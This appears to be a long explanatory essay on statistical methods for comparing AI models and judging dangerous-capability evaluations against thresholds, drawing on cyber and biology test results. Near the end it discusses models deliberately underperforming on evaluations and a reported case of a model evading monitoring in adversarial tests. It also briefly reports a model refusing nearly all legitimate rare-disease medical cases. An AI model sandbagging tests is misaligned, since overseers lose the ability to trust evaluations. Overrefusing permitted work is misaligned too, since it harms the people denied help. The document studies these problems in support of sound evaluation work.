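A non-significant result means that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To conclude that uplift is small, researchers need a confidence interval that excludes every uplift large enough to matter, which is the idea behind an equivalence test.

Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate itself, a trial would need about 320 people per arm.

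Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They conclude that models from mid-2025 did not "substantially increase" completion, and cite the pooled interval as evidence against effects above about 2.6 times. This is reasonable, but a doubling remains possible. The models are also well over a year old, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about current ones.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift, but its data don't support this. The report acknowledges that the trial had only 20 participants and no statistically significant result. Every participant also had one of the two models, so there was no internet-only group from which to measure uplift. The low scores do suggest that most novices would struggle to write a good plan in five hours with either model.

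Uplift trials with few participants don't rule out that a few novices would do much better than the average. If 5% of novices could make unusually effective use of a model, a group of ten would have a 60% chance of including none of them. When one does appear, averaging the scores obscures that person's result, although a developer worried about misuse should be especially interested in how they did it. Reflection published every participant's score, so readers can at least see that one person with Kimi K3 got much further than the other nine.

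## Telling a real change between model generations from noise

An uplift trial usually needs new participants for each model, but two models can attempt the same questions. Comparing their results question by question can reveal changes that would not show in the total scores.

### Comparing models item by item

Suppose an older model solves 10 of 20 items and a newer one solves 16, with one run per item. The same totals can come from different patterns of results:

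| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the item | 10 | 8 |
| Only the newer model solves it | 6 | 8 |
| Only the older model solves it | 0 | 2 |
| Neither solves it | 4 | 2 |
| p-value (exact McNemar test) | 0.031 | 0.109 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the items on which the models disagree. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. In pattern A, all six disagreements favour the newer model. Six coin tosses all land the same way 3.1% of the time, which is the p-value. In pattern B, the split is eight to two, and chance produces a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. An evaluator who has only the totals needs a test for independent samples, such as Fisher's exact test, which gives p = 0.096 for both patterns.

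*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, uses the coin-toss version of the test and notes that it has more power than unpaired tests because it controls for item difficulty. With many disagreements, an approximation is accurate enough. If b items favour the newer model and c favour the older one, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious form, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which should exceed 3.84. The software package *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the approximation above that.

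If each model has attempted each item several times, the evaluator can average the runs and subtract one model's average from the other's on every item. Over n items, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]/n

where A and B are the two models' scores on an item. The covariance is positive when the models find the same items hard, as they usually do. If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller recommends publishing this correlation, ρ, because readers can then compute the paired standard error from two ordinary ones:

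√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With only a few items, a permutation test is safer than assuming a bell curve. The test randomly flips the sign of each item's difference and counts how often this produces an average at least as large as the observed one. For up to 12 items, *evalci* checks every combination of signs.

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a significant difference between the models. In pattern A, the Wilson intervals are 30% to 70% for the older model and 58% to 92% for the newer one, and the paired test finds a significant difference. Readers often check only whether the intervals overlap, which would lead them to miss this difference.

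Checking whether confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference, even when the scores are independent. Suppose two models score 50% and 63% on separate samples, each with a standard error of 4 points. Their 95% intervals, 42% to 58% and 55% to 71%, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so the difference is 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02). When two scores have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 times that error is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times.

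### Two successes against three

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The range is a single item, so there is nothing to pair, and Fisher's exact test is the right choice. The test takes the total of five successes in 20 runs as fixed. If the models were equally able, all 15,504 ways to choose which five runs succeed would be equally likely. Splits of three to two are the most even and the most common, so p = 1. Only 504 of the 15,504 choices (3.3%) put all five successes with one model.

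With 10 runs each, these are the smallest results that reach p < 0.05:

| Successes by the weaker model | Successes the stronger model needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 |

Ten runs of each model can therefore reliably detect only very large changes. If an older model's true success rate is 10%, its successor's would need to be nearly 80% for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a difference. An evaluator would need about 290 runs of each model to distinguish true rates of 20% and 30%.

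The published counts for GPT-5.5 also differ, with 1 success in 10 runs in OpenAI's system card, 2 in 10 in The Decoder's article and 3 in 10 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Extra runs, a different snapshot or rescoring could explain the differences. The newer snapshot of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and comparing the three GPT-5.5 counts with that result gives p-values of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.37, respectively. If a reader applied a strict 0.05 cutoff, their conclusion would depend on one or two runs.

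The newer snapshot's improvement over the older one, from 3 successes to 6, also has a p-value of 0.37. AISI has another reason to call the newer snapshot stronger, which is that it was the first model to complete the industrial range Cooling Tower. If the older snapshot also had 10 attempts there, the newer one's 3 successes against none would give p = 0.21. Together the two results suggest a real improvement, but neither is convincing alone.

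The number of steps a model completes is more informative than whether it succeeds. At the full budget, GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos Preview snapshot both averaged around 22 of the 32 steps, which is better evidence that they are close than their success counts of 2 and 3.

A dozen runs are plenty to detect a large enough change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times, so even two failures by Sol would give p = 0.011. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before the twelfth was stopped by what EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as an unrelated infrastructure problem. Counting that run as a failure wouldn't change the conclusion. The test does not distinguish the two Astra models, because both reached its ceiling.

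### Eighty-six challenges against 34

In FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular, models try to attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

McNemar's test requires the number of challenges both models solved, which can't be worked out from Irregular's totals, but the totals do limit the possible results. Astra solved 52 more challenges than Sol. If Astra solved every challenge that Sol did, then 52 were solved only by Astra and none only by Sol, and z is 7.2. If the models solved no challenges in common, the split is 86 to 34, and z is 52/√120, or 4.7. Even in that unlikely case, chance would produce such a gap only about twice in a million tries. The gain is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 32 at its widest.

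This assumes that the challenges are independent. Several could involve the same piece of software, and a model that understands it might solve them all. But clustering would have to multiply the variance by almost six for z to fall below 1.96.

Unequal numbers of attempts would be a bigger problem if "solved" means solved at least once. As an extreme case, suppose Sol had a 15% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt. It would solve about 34 challenges with one attempt at each and about 87 with three. A model only as able as Sol could therefore have matched Astra's total with three times as many attempts. Nothing suggests that Irregular did this, but stating the number of attempts would rule it out.

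Irregular's other results make that explanation unlikely. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and extra attempts don't inflate an average. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the 10 scenarios. A 32-point gain over 10 scenarios is statistically significant if the standard deviation of the changes per scenario is below about 45 points. Astra also found previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed.

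The gain on FrontierCyber was uneven. Success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, while neither model solved an Elite challenge. Sol's success rate was slightly higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels did not predict how well it would do. An overall increase of 23 points could therefore correspond to quite different gains on different kinds of target.

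Statistical significance also doesn't identify the cause of a change. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) audited a system that answers questions about videos. Adding a transcript seemed to improve accuracy by 3.2 points (p = 0.007), but the version with the transcript also selected its video frames from a larger pool. When both versions used the same pool, the gain disappeared. Similarly, if the harness changes between model generations, evaluators can mistake its effect for a change in the model.

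### What ±9.8 means

On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% (±8.0 points), compared with 52.4% (±9.8 points) for the older GPT-5.4. Whether this difference is more than noise depends on what AISI's margins represent.

If the uncertainties of 8.0 and 9.8 points are standard errors, the 19-point difference has a standard error of √(8.0² + 9.8²), or 12.7 points, which gives z = 1.5 (p = 0.13). If they are half-widths of 95% intervals, each is 1.96 standard errors, so z = 2.9 (p = 0.003).

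AISI's ±9.8 is almost certainly one standard error. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's result for GPT-5.4 as 52.4% ± 19.2%, which is the same score with a margin 1.96 times as large. OpenAI's margins are 95% half-widths, because the card's pass@5 scores of 90.5% ± 12.9% for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4 are exactly the scores and 95% half-widths for 19 and 15 successes on 21 tasks. Reading AISI's margin as one standard error also fits its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes its own margins as "standard mean error bars".

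The unpaired comparison gives z = 1.5, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 44. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 presumably attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise. By Miller's formula, the gain would be significant if the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks were above about 0.5. At a correlation of 0.7, the gain would be 2.7 standard errors. Correlations that high are plausible for two models from the same developer, and AISI already has the data to calculate the correlation for these two.

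GPT-5.5 is clearly better than GPT-5.4 at these 21 tasks and probably better at similar ones. Their scores of 71.4% and 52.4% correspond to 75 and 55 successes in 105 attempts, which is consistent with the five runs per expert task that AISI used in earlier tests. For GPT-5.4, the variance of a single attempt is about 0.25. A standard error of 9.8 points across 21 tasks implies that most of this variance comes from differences between tasks, leaving about 0.07 within each task. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives about 0.10. Run-to-run noise therefore gives the difference between the models a standard error of only 4 points, so the gain is nearly five standard errors.

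The pass@5 scores could not have shown this. A net gain of four tasks gives a p-value of 0.125 if GPT-5.5 solved every task that GPT-5.4 did, and a higher p-value otherwise. Pass@5 counts a task solved once in five attempts the same as one solved every time, so it misses much of the improvement.

AISI's scores also vary between reports. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% in OpenAI's card and 71.4% in AISI's later figures, a change of about one standard error of run-to-run noise. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's first report and 68.6% in the later comparison. Mythos Preview therefore scores higher than GPT-5.5 in the earlier figures but lower in the later ones.

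### How many items a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true change of δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + W_A/R_A + W_B/R_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success rates. W is each model's within-item variance, and R is its number of runs per item. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is about 7.85.

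When each model has one pass-or-fail run per item, the whole bracket equals d − δ², where d is the share of items on which the models disagree. The difference on each item is 1, 0 or −1, so the squared differences average d, and subtracting the square of the average difference, δ², gives the variance. If the models disagree on 30% of items, detecting a 10-point change takes 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01)/0.01, or about 227 items. Detecting a 20-point change takes about 51 items, and a 5-point change about 930.

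An evaluator with a fixed test can turn the formula round to find the minimum detectable difference:

| Items | Minimum detectable difference, with 30% disagreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29 points |
| 50 | 20 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 200 | 11 points |
| 500 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

The figure for 20 items is optimistic. With six disagreements, the exact test gives a significant result only if all six favour the same model, which is a 30-point change. The 30% disagreement rate is only an example. On FrontierCyber, the two models disagreed on 23% to 53% of challenges, and a higher rate means more items are needed to detect the same change.

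The 2026 guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly recommends setting δ to the smallest change that would alter the decision, rather than the change the evaluator hopes to report. For a dangerous-capability test, that might be the smallest gain that would require stronger safeguards.

Repeated runs can also shrink the minimum detectable difference. In a 198-question example from Miller, going from one run per question to 10 reduces it from 13.2 points to 7.5. Correcting a small arithmetic error in the example (ω² should be 1/12, not 1/9) changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

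A test that is too small can also show a change in the wrong direction. Lin compared two ways of choosing video frames on 900 questions and found a difference of 1.2 points. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions each from the same results. The ranking of the two methods reversed in 35.8% of the subsets, and only 2.8% gave a significant result.

A statistically significant change on a small test tends to be larger than the true change. On a 50-item test, if two models get different results on 30% of the items, a gain must be about 15 points to be significant. If the true gain is 10 points, any significant gain will overstate it by about half or more.

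Real improvements can be hard to see in individual runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three coding agents to a larger model and found an average gain 7.1 standard errors above zero, but a single run with the smaller model still beat a single run with the larger one 28% of the time. They estimate that an evaluator would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell the agents apart.

Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes the largest samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that each of eight safety test sets would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance of detecting either that fall or a rise from 0.5% to 1% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The paper also notes that putting an upper bound on one model's rate is much easier. AdvBench's 520 prompts, for example, give only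 a 23% chance of detecting that fall, but a model that gave no harmful answers to them would have a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%.

### Many comparisons at once

Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor on several tests. If the two models are equally capable and there are eight independent tests, each judged at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

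*Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) reports 15 comparisons among versions of three small language models. Two had p-values of 0.027 and 0.050. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/15, or about 0.003, and neither comparison meets it.

As in uplift trials, evaluators can avoid a strict correction by choosing one main comparison for each type of risk in advance. If another test shows an unexpected jump, they can repeat it with fresh items or more runs, since a second independent result is far more convincing than an argument about the right threshold for the first.

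Several small gains can also add up to good evidence of a real change. If a new model beats its predecessor on all eight tests, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, even if none of the gains is significant alone. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Pass@1 and pass@5 scores from the same runs should therefore count as one test, and a better harness could raise every score together. The sign test can also easily miss a large change confined to one skill, which may be the change that matters most.

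### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test set can't show a significant improvement if the older model leaves too few items unsolved. With one run per item, the exact McNemar test needs at least six items that only the newer model solves for a significant result. A 20-item set therefore can't show a significant improvement once the older model solves 15 or more.

Models now score at or near the maximum on many cyber tests. On two groups of Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. These gains may understate the improvement, because harder challenges might have separated the models further. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, so no successor can score higher on that test.

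Tests that are too hard have a similar problem. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, but one could still have come much closer than the other. Partial credit for intermediate steps would help show such a difference.

Evaluators can make an old test harder by restricting the model. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its narrow cyber tasks, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to estimate a trend. Even with this limit, the longest tasks are now too easy for some models. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them.

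The cost or time needed for a success can still reveal a difference when success rates can't. Eventually evaluators need harder items, and they should run the older models on those items too so that they can compare the generations.

### Trends over several generations

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could miss a large increase made of small steps. Suppose any two models get different results on 30% of the items in a 100-item test, and four successive generations each improve by 5 points. Each comparison with the previous model has only about a 15% chance of being significant, but comparing the newest model with the original would detect the total gain of 20 points more than 90% of the time. Keeping one older model as a fixed reference avoids this problem, provided the evaluator also keeps that model's item-by-item results.

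In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. No single model is responsible for the faster trend, because according to AISI the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. Over a year, doubling every 4.1 months would multiply the task length by about 8 and doubling every 5.0 months by about 5, compared with less than 3 for doubling every eight months.

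That check doesn't test how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. Every model attempted the same six long tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit AI models, they affect all the recent estimates, and adding more models would not average this out. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower the estimates, and it has few human timings for such tasks. Refitting the whole trend with each long task left out in turn would show how much the trend depends on any one of them.

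Independent data make the trend more credible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, uses different tasks, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software work. AISI says it is unclear whether the latest models mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, and two models are too few to tell.

Charts of the best score so far, such as those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, need extra care because the line can never fall. Luck alone would raise it, just as luck raises the best score from several snapshots. Over ten equally able models, the rise would average about 1.5 standard errors. The largest increases in the report, such as a rise from 5% to 60% on self-replication tests between 2023 and 2025, are too big for this effect to explain. For smaller increases, a plot of every model's score with its interval is more reliable.

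### Showing that nothing has changed

To support a claim that a new model is no more capable than the last one, evaluators can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin in advance, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at the 5% level.

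Lin's 1.2-point difference had a 90% interval from −1.2 to 3.7 points, so the two methods are equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. Lin chose the 5-point margin because it was the largest gain other researchers had claimed, and says that this was a choice. For a weapons-related test, evaluators should base the margin on the smallest increase in capability that would matter, and fix it before they see the scores.

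If an evaluator only wants to rule out an increase, one of the two tests is enough. When two models are truly equal but disagree on 30% of items, ruling out a 10-point increase with 80% power takes about 185 items. Showing that the difference is within 10 points in either direction takes about 260. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers, so small test sets can rarely support a claim of "no meaningful change".

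The results on The Last Ones don't establish that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview, as The Decoder's headline claims. Mythos Preview had 3 successes and GPT-5.5 had 2, which gives an approximate 95% interval of −26 to 44 percentage points for Mythos Preview's lead. To show that two models with success rates near 25% are within 20 points of each other, evaluators would need about 80 runs of each.

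AISI makes a similar claim with more data. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, it found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed comparably to the best cyber models released four months earlier. If the differences between two models had a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 4.2 points, so even identical average scores would establish equivalence on similar tasks only within about 7 points. Whether that is close enough depends on how quickly scores are rising. If the best models gain 20 points in four months, 7 points corresponds to about six weeks of uncertainty in the estimated lag. If they gain only 7 points in that time, the uncertainty is four months, as large as the lag itself.

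## Reading an uncertain score against a threshold

On the first of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below it. On the second task, both scored well above the threshold, at 0.94 and 0.91.

If each score on the first task has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% intervals are 0.75 to 0.87 for Mythos Preview and 0.73 to 0.85 for Opus 4.6, and both include 0.80. The gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.042, so two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 64% of the time. With no prior view, the probability that the true score is above 0.80 is 63% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Opus 4.6, but the threshold simply classes the first as above and the second as below.

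If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the averages stay at 0.81 and 0.79, it would take about 50 runs of each model to show that they differ. It would take about 100 runs of Mythos Preview to show that it is above 0.80, because its average is only 0.01 above the threshold, half the gap between the two models.

The 0.81 was also the highest score from several snapshots. If four snapshots each had a true score of 0.78 and the same standard error, the highest measured score would typically be 0.81.

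### Three decision rules

Engineers have the same problem when they check whether a measured part is within its permitted size. JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, describes three ways to decide, and all three carry over to capability tests:

- Simple comparison. The evaluator compares the score with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty.
- Ruling out. The evaluator declares the model below the threshold only if the upper bound of the interval is below it.
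- Ruling in. The evaluator declares the model above the threshold only if the lower bound of the interval is above it.

| Interval | Simple comparison | Ruling out | Ruling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the threshold | Below | Ruled out | Not ruled in |
| Across the threshold | Depends on the score | Not ruled out | Not ruled in |
| Entirely above the threshold | Above | Not ruled out | Ruled in |

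With simple comparison, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the score is very close to the threshold. JCGM notes that people who use this method usually also limit the uncertainty. In one example, inspectors accept a measuring instrument only if two standard errors are at most a third of the permitted error. An AI developer could similarly agree to use simple comparison only when the standard error is below a fixed maximum.

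The other two methods leave a gap, called a *guard band*, between the threshold and the score needed for a decision. A guard band of two standard errors limits the chance of wrongly accepting a part to 2.3%. In the virology example, an evaluator using that band could rule out a true score above 0.80 only if the model scored below 0.74.

The direction of the guard band depends on which mistake is worse. If a police radar has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at readings of about 107 km/h or more. Placing the guard band above the limit in this way is called ruling in, and it protects innocent drivers. For a weapons-related capability, the worse mistake is usually to clear a dangerous model, so the guard band belongs below the threshold.

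According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic once internally used "red line" for a dangerous capability and "yellow line" for the test score above which it could no longer rule that capability out. It deliberately set the yellow line below the red line.

### Tests too small to rule anything out

Suppose a developer wants to rule out a success rate of 50% or more, and the model's true rate is 40%. The developer uses the exact one-sided 95% upper bound, which allows at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is at the threshold.

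| Items | Highest score that rules out 50% | Chance of ruling it out if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 25% | 13% |
| 50 | 36% | 34% |
| 100 | 41% | 62% |
| 200 | 43.5% | 86% |

Low thresholds are even harder to rule out. With 20 items, a developer can rule out a 20% success rate only if the model fails every item, and a model with a true rate of 10% would fail all 20 only 12% of the time. But a small test can rule out a capability when the result is far from the threshold. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, for example, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with a threshold of 1.8.

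This strictness may well be intended. A developer who must rule out a capability to avoid expensive safeguards has a reason to build a bigger test. If the developer had to add safeguards only after someone ruled the capability in, a smaller test would help it avoid them. On a 10-item test, a model with a true success rate of 60% would have only a 5% chance of being ruled in at a threshold of 50%.

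The argument against this is that a test with almost no chance of clearing a safe model provides very little information about the model, because the test's size determines the result. False alarms also do harm. For instance, Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards led it to refuse nearly all of the rare-disease cases in the medical test described earlier.

Evaluators can tell these situations apart before running the test by calculating how often it would clear a safe model. If it would do so 80% of the time, a failure to rule out the capability is worth taking seriously. If it would do so only 5% of the time, the developer might as well skip the test, add the safeguards and spend the money on more test items.

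### A third of the experts

The Mythos Preview card also sets a threshold for its expert panel, which rates the model's help with weapons development from 0 to 4. Anthropic would treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful signal that the model could plausibly help make novel weapons.

Suppose 12 experts rate independently, and each has a one-in-three chance of giving a 4. On average four will, which is the number required. The chances of zero, one, two and three top ratings are 0.8%, 4.6%, 12.7% and 21.2%, so the panel will miss the threshold 39% of the time.

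| Chance that each expert gives a 4 | Threshold met with 12 experts | Threshold met with 30 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 6% |
| 33.3% | 61% | 57% |
| 50% | 93% | 98% |

A larger panel makes fewer mistakes when the true share is well above or below a third, but it can't help much when the share is almost exactly a third. Because of rounding, a panel of thirteen experts would need five top ratings instead of four, which raises the miss rate from 39% to 55%. Anthropic's panel had "over a dozen" experts, so this rounding effect could easily have applied.

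The minimum of three makes the rule much stricter for small panels. Two chemistry experts tested Mythos Preview, so they could not have met the threshold on their own. Three chemists tested Mythos 5.1, and all three would have had to give it a 4. Even if each had an 80% chance of doing so, they would have missed the threshold about half the time.

No expert gave Mythos Preview a 4. If 12 independent experts each had a one-in-three chance of giving a 4, the chance of getting none would be less than 1%. The result is therefore far enough from the threshold to meet the stricter standard for ruling out a capability, although the panel's threshold uses simple comparison. The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the experts' ratings are independent. If specialists are generally reluctant to rate a machine as highly as a world-leading expert, recruiting more of them won't remove that bias.

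### Unequal costs

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards (a miss) costs M, and adding unnecessary safeguards (a false alarm) costs F. Adding safeguards then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

F/(F + M)

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving a production process and describes guard bands as implicit approximations of that rule.

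Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the test leaves a 5% probability that the model is dangerous. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. Adding safeguards has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95 units. The developer should add them, even though the model is probably safe. The two options have equal expected loss when the probability of danger is 1/101, or about 1%.

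The next table converts that probability into a score, assuming a danger threshold of 80%, a standard error of 5 points, a bell curve and no strong prior view.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Add safeguards if the score is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 68.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 64.5% |

One objection is that nobody knows these costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should be based on expected harm, but acknowledges that important inputs are missing, especially for biology, where experts have yet to estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

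This is a serious problem for setting the threshold itself. It matters less for choosing the guard band, because the cut-off changes slowly. Raising the cost ratio from 10 to 1,000 lowers it by only about 9 points. Doubling the standard error to 10 points, with the ratio at 100, lowers it by nearly 12. A developer who can't agree on the costs can still make progress by improving the test. (The extreme rows depend heavily on the bell curve, though, and a 20-item test can't show whether that curve is right far from the average.)

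Any rule for acting on an uncertain score implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the developer never states one. Simply comparing the score with the threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad, while accepting at most a 5% probability of danger treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

A better objection is that danger doesn't jump at the threshold. A model with a true score of 81% is barely more dangerous than one at 79%, so mistaking one for the other matters little. With enough information, a developer would estimate the harm at each level of capability and average over the whole interval. Giving each of the two kinds of mistake a fixed weight is a rough substitute for that calculation.

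The amount of testing needed also depends on prior beliefs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards approving an unsafe model as 100 times worse than a needless delay. To justify approval, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, that takes 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

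A test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply needs far fewer attempts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, so three independent campaigns are enough. To measure the real success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator needs a model known to have the capability. The hundreds of prompts within a campaign count as one trial, because the attackers learn from each answer.

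### Combining several tests

Developers rarely rely on one test, and several noisy results together can be more convincing than any of them alone. If the tests measure the same capability on the same scale, correlated errors increase the variance of their average by the same design effect that applies to questions from a shared source. If four tests each have a standard error of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 5 points when the errors are independent and 7.9 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more tests cannot reduce the standard error below 7.1 points.

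When tests measure different skills, as they often do, the right way to combine them depends on how the skills relate to the danger. If any one skill would be dangerous, a developer has to rule out all of them. Requiring this keeps the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model at or below 5%, but a safe model will often not be cleared. If five independent tests would each clear a safe model 80% of the time, all five would clear it only 33% of the time.

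If an attacker would need every skill in a set, showing that a model lacks one of them is enough to clear it. Anthropic's RNA design task tests one such necessary skill. But a developer with five such tests has five chances to get a low score by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of missing a skill the model has, and the errors are independent, a model with all five skills would be wrongly cleared 23% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which here limits the error rate to 1% per test, would keep the overall rate below 5%.

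Shared errors are the biggest problem because they can affect every test at once. In the expert exercises described in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, participants generally used an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses they found were more pronounced in that version, which modestly reduced its confidence in the overall assessment. Adding ten more experts with the same snapshot would not have fixed this. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final model, so those results don't share this flaw.

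Deliberate underperformance would be worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise that it was being tested and do badly on every test. However many tests a model fails, the odds that it is safe can then improve by a factor of 10 at most. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is dangerous can't fall below 9%, far above the 1% limit in the earlier example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues more generally that a shared bottleneck like this limits how much information all the tests together can provide.

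There is some evidence that models could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. This result shows an ability rather than a tendency, but it is a reason to look for evidence that a model couldn't easily fake, such as its performance in ordinary use.

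### When a company can't rule it out

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

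OpenAI acted on preliminary results from the previous few days, along with expert assessments. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of its agentic work, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited to confirm the capability, the stricter controls would have started more than three weeks later.

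The new evidence included a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI built the test because Astra's perfect score on an older benchmark might have reflected flaws that appeared in its training data. Astra also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. One working attack is enough to show that the model can build one, without a confidence interval. It is harder to show that the model can do this in "many" systems, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many. OpenAI's conclusion that it "cannot rule out" this capability was therefore a judgement, with no stated error rate. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with additional safeguards.

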